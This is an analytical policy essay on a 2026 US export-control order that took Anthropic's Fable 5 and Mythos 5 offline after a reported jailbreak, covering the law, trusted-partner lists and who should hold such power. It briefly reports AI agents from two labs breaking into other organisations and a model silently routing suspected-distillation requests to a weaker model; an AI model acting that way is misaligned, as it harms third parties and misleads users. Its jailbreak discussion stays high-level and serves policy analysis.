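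The dispute over whether Anthropic refused is partly about wording. Both sides agree that officials wanted the jailbreak fixed or the models withdrawn. According to the Anthropic source's timeline, both models were still online almost three hours after the deadline, so Anthropic evidently did not comply in time. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". Anthropic could have paused access within 90 minutes, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in that time.

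Moussouris thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier blocks the technique, but she was right that a fix would have a drawback. Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Lutnick's letter contained no evidence. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested its old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the body Kessler pointed to thinks highly of the safeguards that were in place on 12 June. CAISI might still have considered the underlying model so dangerous that even strong safeguards were not enough, but the government would need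 to say so.

Personal hostility may have made the dispute worse. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and resented Anthropic's decision to consult her. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with an earlier quarrel, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But Rozenshtein reports that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

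### The claim about Chinese access

On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported a more serious allegation in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One unnamed person said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group, how it had got access, or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

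Herrera and Nolan relay a different account from The Washington Post, in which the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked, several weeks before the June order. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

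The two stories may have the same origin, but neither account establishes this. Even if the suspicion was correct, it concerned a leak through a chosen partner, which the government could address by having that partner removed. It has little to do with whether the public could jailbreak Fable 5. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. If so, Amazon's discovery may have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

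### How the letter worked in law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. BIS normally lists the items it controls, and exporters check whether their products are on the list. The Biden administration had added an entry for the weights of advanced AI models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. When Commerce wanted to restrict two models a year later, it had no such entry to use.

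BIS can avoid the list by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letter to Anthropic did not go through such a review.

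Lutnick cited two provisions. One, the regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service or be used for its work. It applies to a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the ban covered all foreigners, even a Danish hospital that wants to check its software. Harvard Law Review finds it odd to base such a ban on this regulation, and notes that Lutnick did not say what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

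The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce had never before used it against a commercially available AI model. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the section requires for identifying such technologies and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process.

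Someone in California can receive an export under a separate provision, the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Letting a French engineer read controlled source code in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to France. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but people on temporary work visas do, including some Anthropic employees.

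### Is using a hosted model an export?

The rule fits model weights reasonably well, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send a question and get an answer. The dispute is over whether this exchange "releases" anything the law controls.

Rozenshtein offers the best argument for the government, which is that the controlled technology is the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a foreign user gets Fable 5 to explain how to build such software, Anthropic has released that information to him, even though the weights have not moved. Commerce could add that nobody knows in advance which conversation will produce a dangerous answer, so it had to stop foreigners from using the model until the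 safeguards were good enough.

The government can also point to distillation, which could give a foreign company part of what it would have gained by stealing the weights. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this danger, because it has often accused Chinese companies of distillation.

Harvard Law Review finds neither argument convincing. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, not for particular answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers might help someone develop. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, much as a company can distil a model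 from its answers. Since the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model one.

The comparison between distillation and object code is good but not perfect. Reconstructing source code is slow and inefficient, whereas copying a model can be quick, if the White House is right about Kimi K3. Even so, the distillation argument is too broad. Distillation works on ordinary answers as well as forbidden ones, so the argument would justify restricting Fable 5 even if nobody had ever jailbroken it, and it applies to every other good American model too. The argument from dangerous answers is stronger, but it supports a narrower order, aimed at specified kinds of help with cyberattacks.

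The First Amendment is a further difficulty, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech and a model's answers are mostly words. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that Anthropic could use this exemption. But Anthropic's best argument is that customers who receive only answers have not received the software, and if so, it is hard to say that Anthropic has disseminated the software to them.

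It is unclear whether another statute would have served the government better. Treasury sanctions can cover some services, and those on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But those sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

Rozenshtein thought Commerce had at least a plausible legal framework, while the Harvard Law Review called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". But both accept that Commerce could probably control the weights, and both doubt that ordinary use of a hosted model is an export. Controlling only the weights would have left Fable 5 online for the public.

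### The lawsuit and the bill

A court nearly had to decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also claimed no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

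A week after Legion filed its complaint, Lutnick lifted the controls. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore didn't settle whether the government had the power to impose the controls. The government can impose controls by letter in an evening and lift them less than three weeks later, before a judge has time to examine them. If Commerce sends another letter, the next company will face the same uncertainty about whether it is lawful.

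In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Rozenshtein treats it as a sign that existing law does not normally cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. Enacting the bill would strengthen the government's position but probably would not settle the matter, because the model would still have to count as controlled technology.

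The uncertainty does little to weaken the letter as a threat. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next frontier developer to come forward for a voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model if its developer doesn't take part. A company deciding whether to volunteer would be unwise to rely on the disclaimer in Trump's June order.

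### What the shutdown could have prevented

The security argument for restricting a model is that it denies attackers an advantage. How much advantage the June order denied them depends on what they would have used instead. If other models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, an attacker who lost Amazon's technique on Fable 5 could get equivalent help elsewhere that evening. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. Jenkins has an interest in selling defences, but his account supports the view that Fable 5 was not the only model an attacker could use.

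The order makes more sense as a precaution against jailbreaks that nobody had completed yet. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its classifiers. If somebody had completed the jailbreak AISI's team had begun, anyone with an account might have gained access to the best hacking model in the world. Taking the model offline removed this danger for nearly three weeks and gave Anthropic time to improve its safeguards. The case for such a pause is respectable, but it would have been stronger if officials had cited AISI's findings and said what Anthropic needed to fix.

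Nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users, though. Anthropic already blocked access from China and, according to Axios, kept its advanced models from foreign adversaries. The order therefore mostly added restrictions on citizens of friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American ransomware gang would have kept its access. Just Security reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the administration had been loosening its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

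Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because they knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model for everyone. This is an inference about motives, but it fits what an unnamed official told Axios, which was that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national-security systems were "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. On this view, the order was meant to give defenders time.

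Nineteen days gives defenders little time to repair flaws. In the more favourable of the hypothetical cases used earlier for the head start, they repair half of their remaining flaws every two months, or about a fifth in nineteen days. At the slower rate of half every six months, they repair about 7% in that time. Both estimates assume that defenders keep working at their usual speed, which the order made harder for those who had been relying on the restricted models.

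### What defenders lost

Mythos 5 went offline even though nobody had reported a jailbreak of it. Its users didn't need one because they had permission to use it for security work. Vetted American defenders lost access for two weeks, and Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer. Allied governments also lost access to a defensive tool. Customers of Fable 5 lost the ability that had caused the alarm, finding and fixing faults in code, which Moussouris called "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security".

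The loss is easy to exaggerate, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models remained available. If these were as useful to attackers as the signatories of the open letter maintained, they must also have been of considerable use to defenders. So if Fable 5 added nothing to what attackers already had, the order looks pointless but also less harmful, since defenders would not have been helpless without the model.

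Vetted defenders could use Mythos 5 at full strength, whereas attackers could reach its abilities only by defeating Fable 5's safeguards. Shutting down both models therefore took away a strong tool that defenders already had because attackers might have gained access to its abilities. The government could have avoided much of this loss by asking only for Fable 5 to be withdrawn and leaving Mythos 5 with its vetted users. It adopted roughly that arrangement on 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown.

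### Why rival models stayed available

Commerce restricted no other company's models in June, although Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about all of them. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

AISI's tests give this distinction some support. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones 6 times in 10, compared with 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 could also do harm, so anyone basing a rule on tests like these would have to explain why the lower success rate is acceptable and the higher one is not.

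Anthropic and the official were also comparing different things. The official was asking how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, and by that measure Mythos 5 was probably more dangerous than its rivals. Anthropic was asking what Amazon's technique had unlocked, and it had apparently unlocked nothing that rival models didn't offer. Both questions matter, because a weak jailbreak of a very powerful model may be less urgent than a complete jailbreak of a mediocre one, but it may also be a sign that worse jailbreaks will follow.

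Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By these criteria, Amazon's technique was easy to find but added very little. Companies that sell frontier models have an interest in a scale that makes most jailbreaks look minor, so someone else should check the scores. But the government used no published scale, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have treated the same discovery in a competitor's model the same way.

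Another weakness of the official's bar is that Commerce can send letters to American companies but cannot require Z.ai's users in Shanghai to get a licence. By late September, Anthropic's researchers were comparing Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview.

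## Who counts as trusted, and who decides?

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and attached a list of them. Anyone who wants a powerful model to reach trustworthy people before hostile ones needs such a list, or at least a rule for drawing one up. The result is a hierarchy of trust, a ranking of developers, states or people by whether they may hold or use powerful models.

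Critics of this ranking point out that it does not follow from evidence about the threat. AISI can test whether a model would be dangerous in hostile hands, but testing a model cannot establish whether a Danish hospital is more likely to misuse it than an American bank. Whoever draws up the list has to make that judgement, and people who draw up such lists usually rank themselves first. Under Trump's June order, for example, the government sees a model before the "other trusted partners" do. The ranking may still be correct, but the people who benefit from it are poorly placed to check it.

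RUSI reduces the complaint to three questions: who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts versions of a model with fewer safeguards, and it does not object to tiers as such. This complaint is narrower than an objection to excluding anyone, and it is harder to answer.

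The word "trusted" covers several qualities. RUSI separates access for governments, for independent evaluators who test a model's safety, and for defenders who repair their own systems. An evaluator needs to be competent and independent of the developer. A defender such as a water company needs software worth repairing and staff who won't let a password leak. The phrase "trusted partner" does not show which of these qualities an organisation has, and RUSI regards it as a political designation used in place of a technical one.

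### Organisations: Glasswing, Daybreak and Gold Eagle

Developers have chosen their own early users for years. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with a fixed set of companies, mostly ones whose software or services many others depend on. OpenAI has a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model.

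It makes sense to begin with companies like Microsoft and Apple because their repairs protect everyone who uses their products. But CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the developers' lists often included major business customers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer chose these customers because they are the most important defenders or to reward them for their business. RUSI adds that some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had been given or how freely they could test the model.

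Anthropic later planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). By then, the company was no longer deciding alone which organisations to include.

On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models. It was allegedly doing this through Gold Eagle, a programme that the White House had launched with industry that week to deal with cyber threats. Quartz (2026) relays one CNBC source's claim that companies would need Washington's agreement before bringing partners into a model launch.

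A White House official denied that the government approves releases. *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, reporter.gr's Greek account of the CNBC story, adds that the official said all cooperation is voluntary and the companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. This doesn't fully answer the allegation, because officials could leave the launch date to OpenAI and still remove a particular bank from the list of early users.

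Accounts of the same CNBC story also differ on whether the change had happened yet. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists "now require government approval". According to reporter.gr, the new mechanism could give the White House this role if implemented.

O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that in late June only customers approved by the administration could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, quoted OpenAI as saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which is not the same as asking permission.

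Officials chose some of the recipients in June and have influenced the choice since. The clearest case is Lutnick's list for Mythos 5, which had legal force until he dropped the licence requirement four days later. Anonymous sources also allege a permanent veto under Gold Eagle, but this is unconfirmed.

A programme that is voluntary in law can still be hard to refuse. hightechir points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government's threshold for a covered model is classified, so a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Early access is also worth money to the partners who get it, and a developer outside the process has no say in choosing them.

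The Center for American Progress imagines how a government could abuse this power. The administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Or it could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but with secret criteria and a secret list, the public might not find out if it did. A Democratic president would have the same opportunity for abuse.

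In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Department would soon designate more than two dozen American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as AI "national champions". The benefits could include faster export licences, federal financing and government help abroad. The department can already stop a company's exports by letter, and it could then also decide which companies get licences faster.

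Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that Commerce then selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms, to sell packages of American AI technology overseas. Industry groups had submitted 78 applications during a window that closed on 30 June, and Commerce opened a second route on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. Firms could apply openly, and Commerce published the names of the winners. The framework for reviewing frontier models is less open, although choosing who gets help with sales is much less sensitive than choosing who gets a hacking tool.

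### States: from the AI Diffusion Rule to the June shutdown

The Biden administration tried to rank whole countries. In its last days, in January 2025, it published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. According to The Hill's *US-China race takes center stage as Trump defines AI policy*, the rule would cap the number of chips most countries could buy but exempt a few allies and partners. China was already under stricter controls.

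The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, but not open-weight models. Controlling both chips and weights made sense because a country without the chips to train a frontier model might otherwise import a finished one.

A country's tier depended mainly on Washington's view of its government, regardless of how its hospitals and universities had behaved. BIS made some allowance for this by adding exceptions to the licence requirements and revising a scheme that let data centre operators earn some trust of their own as "validated end users".

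The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, after industry and partner countries protested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS only announced then that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but BIS had told its officials not to enforce it.

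The regulation that removed the old tiers introduced a shorter ranking. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries to China unacceptable, and that the Commerce Secretary may add other countries after consulting one other senior official. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, so an exporter can supply an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence if it reports the sale, but needs a licence to supply a Malaysian company there.

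The exclusion depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how well it guards its chips, though officials may have evidence that American companies guard theirs better. Another part of the same regulation comes closer to judging conduct. Anywhere in the world, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. A data centre in Malaysia or Norway can avoid this requirement by turning down that business.

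Allied governments learned in June 2026 that they could lose access to American AI models as well as chips. Elly Rostoum argued for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, that the US government can now use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, acting alone and leaving others without meaningful recourse. In the week before it lifted its controls, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI. The US was relying on them to help supply the AI industry while restricting their use of the industry's best models. The State Department told Combs that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

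Europe responded by seeking access to American models and planning its own. A European Commission spokesman told Axios on 1 July that the Commission wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing, and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He said European legislation was not up for negotiation. RUSI describes a new Commission package to develop European AI tools and infrastructure, and a British industrial group, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. But a sovereign model a year behind the frontier would not find the flaws that the best American model finds. Leaders at the June G7 summit knew that they could not rely only on homegrown AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

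The June order was a particularly bad way to sort states because some of the best testers are foreign. CEPA notes that both the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release. AISI, the British tester, later made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which is still the best public evidence that Fable 5 was risky. Under the order's terms, AISI's British staff were among the foreigners who could no longer receive the model without a licence.

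### The case for open models in poorer countries

Governments in poorer countries have even less influence over an American list of partners. Many of these governments, and many developers in their countries, prefer open-weight models for practical reasons. The Stimson Center argues that closed models often cost more and are harder to adapt to non-Western needs, whereas a developer can cheaply tailor an open model to a local language or health service. Users can also run an open model on their own machines, which keeps their data local and prevents the US government from switching the model off.

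RUSI lists several regional AI projects, including SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, UlizaLlama in Africa and Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February 2026. Such projects often need a model to build on, and Chinese companies provide good ones. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and even Singapore, a wealthy country, has based its national programme on it. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

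Excluding these countries therefore may not keep a powerful model from them for long. It can also weaken US security, because an American developer can watch for attacks on its hosted model but cannot see what the same customer does with Qwen on a private server.

It is less certain how much this should worry Washington. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, but he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. An excluded ministry can easily download a model but may lack the chips to run it for millions of people. The threat to go elsewhere is therefore more credible for everyday services than for the most demanding ones.

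Open models also carry dangers. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that versions stripped of their refusals circulate publicly. She did not accept that their value to researchers outweighs the potential misuse. Helping a Peruvian clinic can be a good reason to publish a model, but a criminal can then download it too. The argument from poorer countries shows that restriction harms people and that someone should count that harm, but it doesn't show that every model should be open.

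### Persons: nationality as a stand-in for trustworthiness

The June order sorted people by citizenship and immigration status. Under the order, a researcher on a temporary visa who had helped build Fable 5 needed a licence to receive it, but American customers did not.

Nationality appeals to officials because they can check it on a passport, but they have no comparable way to check loyalty. Nationality can also indicate some risk, since a hostile government can threaten a researcher's parents at home even if the researcher has no sympathy with it. But that risk depends on where the parents live, so an American citizen with family in the same city is just as exposed.

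Even a strong statistical link between nationality and spying would justify less than people tend to assume. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them citizens of a rival state, and that one in 100 of those citizens would pass secrets to that state, compared with one in 1,000 of their colleagues. These figures are invented, and they make nationality a far better predictor than anyone has shown it to be. If the laboratory dismissed all 100, it would lose one spy and 99 honest researchers on average. The remaining 900 would include 0.9 spies on average, so nearly half the original risk would remain.

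The dismissals could be justified if one stolen file could cause a catastrophe, but the laboratory has options that don't involve dismissing anyone. RUSI recommends established information-security principles, such as giving each person only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. A rule that no single employee can copy a model's weights works against spies of every nationality, including the 0.9 spies whom the dismissals would have missed. The June order was even cruder than the imaginary dismissals because it treated researchers from Canada and China alike.

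Alliance is a similarly weak guide to which organisations to trust. It is some evidence of a government's intentions, but little evidence that a particular company there keeps its accounts secure. American officials suspected Anthropic's South Korean partner of ties to China, and if they were right, alliance was a poor guide in that case. But nobody could test their suspicion, so it was also a poor guide if they were wrong.

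### Firms that warn of danger and profit from it

Developers also rank people, and they have rivals. In July 2026, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. These models were undercutting the two companies on price. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, described the timing of the companies' calls to slow frontier development as "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

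Measures that keep out adversaries often keep out competitors too. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it passed certain requests to an older, weaker model. The Stimson Center reports that the company told users about the switch unless the request looked like distillation. AI researchers accused Anthropic of hampering open-source research and misleading its customers. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. Blocking distillation may stop a Chinese company from copying a dangerous skill, but it may also stop an American university from building a cheap alternative, and Anthropic's sales would benefit in both cases.

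Amazon also had conflicting interests in the June shutdown. CEPA points out that Amazon, whose report raised the alarm about Fable 5, was both a competitor of Anthropic and an investor in it. Its motives therefore don't help much in deciding whether the report was sound.

Loke and von Thun both think the companies' fears are largely genuine. Von Thun told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxiety. Commercial interests can coincide with real dangers, as when pharmaceutical companies profit from regulators keeping out badly made drugs that do kill people.

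A company's warning is better judged by what it commits the company to. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, and Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models would apply to Anthropic's too. Both suggest that its warnings are sincere, although a large company can afford tests more easily than a small one. A demand to restrict only foreign or open-weight developers would place no burden on the company and deserves much closer scrutiny. Outsiders should also be able to repeat the test behind a warning. AISI could test GLM-5.3's safeguards, for example, so that nobody has to rely on Anthropic's account of how weak they are.

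### Why some ranking is unavoidable

Defenders of a hierarchy of trust can reply that some actors belong at the bottom because of what they have done. The former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets is one example. Another, if Anthropic's account is accurate, is the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025. Nobody has to wait for such a group to attack again before refusing it an account. But an argument based on conduct supports excluding that group and anyone who works for it, not a Chilean university or a French engineer.

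Every rule on dangerous technology also ranks the people who might hold it. A pharmacist, for example, may keep morphine when her neighbour may not. Most people accept this without thinking that pharmacists are better people. They accept it because the pharmacist passed an examination that her neighbour could have taken, the rules are public, and a board that wants to strike her off has to give reasons and hear her side. The comparison is a good argument against the view that ranking is wrong in itself, but a poor defence of a secret list, which lacks the features that make the pharmacist's privilege acceptable.

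The complaint that those who decide whom to trust put themselves first is also weaker than it sounds when applied to developers. Anthropic had Mythos Preview first because it built the model, and no fairer procedure could have changed that. A government that puts itself next has to give a reason. Testing for dangers that only its agencies understand is a good reason, and it justifies letting those agencies examine the model. Letting them use the model for their own operations, or choose who else gets it, needs a separate argument.

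Officials sometimes have to act before they can explain why, and publishing some of their evidence would reveal their sources. The Center for American Progress, one of the sharper critics of the current arrangements, accepts that the June restrictions may have been legitimate and that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. In return, it asks for disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

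### What are the excluded owed?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to write a hierarchy of trust into law. It defines nuclear-weapon states by date rather than conduct, recognising only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

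In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help them with it promise to do so. All parties, including the five, also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The excluded states have long complained that the five have done too little to keep this promise. India never joined, objecting that the treaty discriminated between states that had the bomb and those that did not. Nearly every state still accepted the bargain, because most of them preferred an unfair world with five nuclear powers to one with thirty.

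Aschenbrenner wants a similar bargain for superintelligence. For the models of 2026, the comparison suggests that the excluded are owed at least three things. They should share in the benefits, which for a model like Mythos means prompt repairs to the software they use and early warning of unrepaired flaws. They should have some assurance that those who hold the model will not use it against them. And they should have a say in the terms. The states without nuclear weapons signed a treaty, but nobody asked any allied government before the June shutdown. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates minister, requested roughly this kind of say when he told Axios that strategic partners should help set standards instead of having them imposed.

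In one respect, the excluded are better off than under the nuclear treaty. When Microsoft uses a restricted model to repair Windows, a clinic in Lima gets the repair without having access to the model. But this only works for software that a trusted partner maintains. If the city's water company runs a program that a local firm wrote twenty years ago, nobody on an American list of trusted partners is likely to check it.

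In another respect, countries shut out of a model like Mythos are worse off than those that give up nuclear weapons, which lose a means of attack and deterrence but can still run their power stations. The excluded countries lose a tool for protecting themselves, while criminals may soon have an open-weight model that can attack them. The greater the danger from attackers, the more these countries need help with defence, so a government that restricts a model because of that danger takes on some responsibility for those it leaves without it.

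### Earned and assumed trust

A government or company that wants its ranking to reflect earned trust can hold it to four tests.

The criteria should be public. A hospital that wants access to a restricted model should know whether it needs a security team, a vetted administrator or a certain kind of network. Publishing the criteria need not reveal any intelligence, and a foreign hacker learns little from knowing that applicants must have competent staff. RUSI suggests starting with minimum rules on disclosure, including what triggers a review and what trusted status requires, because full standards take years. The EU has published its rules on access, but the White House's framework of August 2026 provides no public criteria.

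The ranking should be based on applicants' conduct, including whether they have leaked restricted material, how quickly they repair known flaws, and whether they report their own mistakes. The same criteria must apply to the organisations ranked highest. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations in 2026. A ranking that ignored this but excluded a Danish hospital because of its nationality would not measure trustworthiness.

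Someone other than the ranker should be able to review and reverse the decision. A company can offer an appeal to an outside panel. A court is the natural reviewer of a government's decision, and it can examine classified evidence in private if necessary. The June order did not get such a review because Lutnick lifted it before a judge could rule.

Finally, those who are excluded need a way to qualify. Requiring evidence of conduct makes this difficult, because a small firm in Nairobi that has never had access to a restricted model has no record of handling one well. A developer can solve this by hosting the model. It can start the firm on a limited version, monitor its use, and widen its access as its record grows or close the account if something goes wrong. The tiers of access that Anthropic announced in October could work this way if Anthropic publishes how applicants move up.

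By these tests, the chip regulation of November 2026 is a clear improvement on the June letter. BIS published the text, invited public comments until 19 January 2027, and tied part of the control to what a data centre does. But a Malaysian operator with a clean record still needs a licence that a neighbouring American operator does not need.

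## Is a government a safer holder of this power than a company?

Public criteria and a right of appeal would improve any list of trusted users, but they don't settle whether officials or executives should draw it up. Either group could abuse the power to hold back a model, or use it badly. Which group is safer depends largely on what each knows and wants, but the hardest question is who could stop them from misusing the power.

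### The case for government

Voters can remove a president who allows the release of a dangerous model or keeps a useful one from hospitals, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". That principle is sound regardless of who was right in the dispute.

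A government can also learn and do things that a company cannot. Suppose a firm in Rotterdam applies for a restricted model and says it protects the port's computers. Anthropic can check the firm's registration and interview its staff, but an intelligence agency may have read messages showing that a foreign intelligence service pays those staff. If an Anthropic employee is passing files to the same service, the government can tap his phone and arrest him, while Anthropic can do little more than dismiss him.

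A government's power to compel companies matters even if everyone at those companies means well. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry, however dangerous it thinks the model is. A government can make all its domestic companies wait. It can also demand documents they would rather keep private.

If the government doesn't make these decisions, a few executives with a great deal of money at stake will. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that keeping government weak doesn't stop executives from influencing public decisions either. In June, officials restricted two models after Amazon's chief executive told them about a jailbreak, and Rasser says it is unclear whether any third party had validated the claim. He calls a system in which untested corporate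 claims dictate public outcomes "the very definition of capture".

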